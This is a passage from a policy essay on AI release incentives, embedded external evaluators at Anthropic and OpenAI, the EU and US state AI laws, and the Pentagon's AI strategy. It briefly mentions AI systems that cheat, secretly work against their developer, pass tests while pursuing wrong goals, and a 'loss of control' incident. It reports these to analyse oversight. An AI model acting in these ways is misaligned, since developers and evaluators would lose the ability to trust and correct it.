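If B waits, A earns $2.4 billion by releasing now and $2 billion by waiting. If B releases now, A earns $0.8 billion by releasing now and $0.4 billion by waiting. Either way, A gains $0.4 billion by releasing now, because it wins or keeps $1 billion of business and adds only $0.6 billion to its own risk. B has the same incentives, so both release now and earn $0.8 billion each, when they could have earned $2 billion each by waiting.

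This conclusion fails if a company would lose less business by waiting than it should expect to lose from an accident by releasing early. If only $0.5 billion of business were at stake, each company should wait whatever the other did. The stake could be that small if customers are loyal, or if the companies already sell all their computing capacity. Even with $1 billion at stake, waiting is better if the chance of an accident exceeds 1 in 30.

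Liability can also reverse the result. In the example, a company that causes an accident loses no more than its rival does. If courts made it pay another $25 billion to the victims, its expected loss from an early release would rise by $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion, which is more than the $1 billion of extra business it would gain.

The companies may also face the same choice with every new model. Suppose each waits on every model unless the other has released one early, after which it never waits again. Releasing early then gains a company $0.4 billion once and loses it $1.2 billion on every later model. Waiting is more profitable for any company that values profit on the next model at more than a quarter of the same profit today. The threat of retaliation works only if each company can see whether its rival did the safety work, and if they will compete again. The signatories were worried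 about companies automating AI research, which might give the first to succeed a lead that nobody could close. A threat to retaliate later wouldn't deter a company that expected such a lead.

Finally, the example assumes that the companies can't make a binding agreement. If they could, both would agree to wait. American antitrust law is one obstacle. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argued that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies from cooperating on safety even when the benefit can be shown. Felstead (2026) later warned that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had suggested.

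An agreement between two companies also does little to restrain a third that stays out. Opponents of a slowdown make this argument about China. In September 2026 the Pentagon's chief AI official, Cameron Stanley, called a slowdown "unilateral disarmament", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. His objection applies to the United States stopping alone, not to the letter's request for tools that could slow the whole frontier.

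### What outside evaluators may see

Outside evaluators could provide some of the missing independence, but they have mostly worked at the developer's invitation. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside testing as something the company invites experts to do. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published report. METR disclosed this to readers.

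Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) called for "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with about the same access as its employees, because some dangers arise before a model is finished. Apollo offers this service, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but the timing of the Hugging Face break-in supports that conclusion.

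In September 2026, Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Both companies said evaluators should control their own publications. But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cited two unnamed people who said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew controlled their conclusions and publications, but that it kept a right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports.

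The companies reasonably worry about trade secrets, since an evaluator who has seen one company's training methods could later work for another. But the same information can be both a trade secret and the best evidence of a risk. If a model learned to cheat because of a particular training method, an evaluator can't fully explain the danger without describing the method.

Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its results. The company also listed conditions for independence, including that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they examine. The independence of its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, is harder to judge. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic pays Accenture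 for the work and that the two already ran a joint business group. Accenture is unlikely to fail without Anthropic's money, but it has a commercial relationship to protect.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) collected many of the terms, and some of the evaluators published their own terms.

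| Evaluator | What it examines at OpenAI | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

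The terms for Apollo gave OpenAI some control over what Apollo can publish. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stressed Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also described the conditions under which Transluce's staff would work.

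Several researchers said that this fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). In the same article, OpenAI said that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet, that it expected to deepen the arrangements, and that evaluators could ask to speak to employees it hadn't approved in advance. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and the choice of evaluators but agreed that it didn't meet the commitment.

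More time inside the company would help. Three outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face incident in only six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. (The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, but the researchers themselves described this limitation.)

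Even with better access, evaluators would lack the powers of SUBSAFE's reviewers. Neither company has announced that an embedded evaluator can stop a release, and both can let the arrangement lapse. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) acknowledged that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions. Publishing the findings could give them some influence, because a company that ignored a damaging report would have to explain itself to customers, courts and governments.

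### What the law required in December 2026

The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They must test these models, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The duties began to apply to new models on 2 August 2025, and the Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce them.

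The European Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. It can also call on a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. A developer that breaks the rules or refuses to take such a measure faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A fine of that size could change the two-company example. For a developer with a turnover of $50 billion, 3% is $1.5 billion, while releasing early gained it only $0.4 billion. The developer would do better to wait if it thought the chance of the maximum fine was above 27%. If it thought the Commission was unlikely to act, or would probably impose only a small fine, it would still release early.

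The Act is a limited safeguard. A developer can release a model without the Commission's approval and has considerable freedom to choose its tests and safeguards. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, which may make it less effective against accidents such as the Hugging Face break-in. Mistral's last place in the Future of Life Institute's July safety index is awkward for the EU, but the index was published before the Commission's enforcement powers began, so it doesn't show how well those powers work.

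California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who report dangers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer can still lower its standards by rewriting the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The penalties are also small compared with what delay can cost, since it would take 400 violations at the maximum penalty to cancel the $0.4 billion gain in the example.

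New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar model and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

States can also use the courts. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. He also blamed a culture that put growth and rapid development before safety. These are allegations, but a trial could bring out internal records that show what the company gave up and why, which voluntary disclosures have rarely done.

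The main new federal measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading developers signed in September 2026. Their commitments included working with independent outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI said its embedded evaluators were partly meant to keep this promise, so the accord may have had some effect. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that broke it would be embarrassed but would not be fined.

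| Rule | Start | Can a developer waive the requirement alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Company safety framework | Set by each company | Yes, unless a law requires the company to follow it |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Yes, at a cost to its reputation |
| California's law | 1 January 2026 | It can't waive the duty to publish and follow a framework, but can rewrite the framework |
| New York's law | 1 January 2027 | Much the same as in California, once the law is in force |
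| EU AI Act | Enforcement from 2 August 2026 | No, though it chooses many of the methods |

Of these rules, only the EU's imposes a duty to reduce a risk that the developer cannot waive on its own. Unlike SUBSAFE, none of them requires a certificate in advance.

### The Pentagon as a customer

A large customer can impose requirements where the law doesn't, as airlines and armed forces have long done with aircraft. The Pentagon could do the same with AI, but under its January 2026 strategy it uses its buying power mainly to get models sooner.

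The Department of War (2026) issued the strategy on 9 January as a memorandum in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. He wanted suppliers to make their newest models available to troops within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. He also told officials to measure how fast projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions, and to base future funding mainly on use and mission effect.

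In the memorandum's most quoted sentence, Hegseth tells the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He never defined "alignment". *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, took it in the usual AI sense of systems pursuing the goals people intend. But related words elsewhere in the memorandum refer to agreement with policy. The strategy is "aligned" with the president's AI plan, and existing guidance must be brought into line with the new directives. The sentence could therefore mean that the department shouldn't wait for models that behave exactly as intended, or that it shouldn't wait for all its offices and policies to agree.

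The technical meaning seems more likely to me, because the sentence compares risks in a document about deploying AI models, and readers in that field would understand it that way. The text doesn't settle the question, so anyone who quotes the sentence as proof that the Pentagon knowingly accepts misaligned AI is relying on an interpretation.

The passage on testing is clearer but still ambiguous. Hegseth called for the removal of "blockers" to a list that includes data sharing, hiring, and test and evaluation. Removing blockers to testing could mean giving testers more staff and equipment, just as removing blockers to hiring means hiring people faster. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he saw testing rules as an obstacle too. He also ordered a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with the power to waive any requirement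 that isn't in a statute. In a speech three days later, he called such barriers "operational risks", according to Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

This board could not waive the live-fire law, because it is a statute, but it might waive a testing rule that exists only in department policy. The board sits under the research and engineering chief, who also receives the monthly reports on the projects' progress and so has reason to want them to move quickly.

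Hegseth argues that military AI is a race won by the side that learns faster. He wanted soldiers to try new tools in the field, report back within days and get improved versions quickly. The argument has some force for common faults, which show up quickly in use, but much less for rare ones.

The right balance also depends on what the AI does. The strategy's seven leading projects range from software for office work to agents that help with "kill chain execution", meaning the steps from finding a target to attacking it. An office assistant's mistake wastes someone's time, but a targeting system that misreads an image may kill the wrong people. Haste could be right for the office assistant and wrong for the targeting system, but the memorandum applies the same ranking of the two risks to every project.

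CNAS accepted the urgency but questioned whether neglecting alignment would save time. Better models usually make fewer mistakes, but a system that has learned the wrong goal may pursue it more effectively as it improves. It may also pass its tests and fail only in unfamiliar conditions, which are common in war. CNAS expected trust to replace ability as the main limit on models' use as they become more capable. If so, a department that neglects alignment now may later have powerful systems that it doesn't trust enough to use.

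In *The Pentagon's AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, Abou-Elias and Hartung wrote that the Pentagon's AI strategy measures success by the rate of adoption, not by reliability or performance. This is partly unfair, since Hegseth's measures include the effect on missions, but he required no measure of reliability or safety. Officials who gain funding for speed and use have a reason to neglect work that improves neither, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model.

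The Pentagon has also pressed developers to give up their own limits on how their models are used. The memorandum requires AI contracts to allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using its model in lethal autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans. Nguyen and Horowitz recount in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* that the department then declared the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers. In the F-35 programme, by contrast, the Pentagon at least wrote a survivability requirement for the contractor to meet.

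Hegseth also has a reasonable argument that a private company shouldn't decide what an elected government's armed forces may lawfully do. However, some lawful uses are still unsafe because a model isn't yet reliable enough for them.

The dispute also showed that the Pentagon can't easily replace a supplier. It told contractors to remove Anthropic's products, but within a month it said they could ignore the instruction for now, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Kane and Chaudhry (2026) noted in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command had used Anthropic's Claude in a recent operation. A developer with a model that good has some power to insist on limits on its use, but a weaker competitor would probably have to accept the customer's terms.

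Later rules were less one-sided. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 directed agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit government use of their AI, but it also required AI to be reliable, keep working in unexpected conditions, follow the commander's intent and remain controllable. In September, a new Pentagon instruction required people to review and approve any change AI makes to safety-critical software functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

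Checking these requirements takes staff. The office that has overseen the military's responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled three of its ten posts in February 2026, a month after Hegseth announced his strategy. Oliverio (2026) reported this GAO finding in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*.
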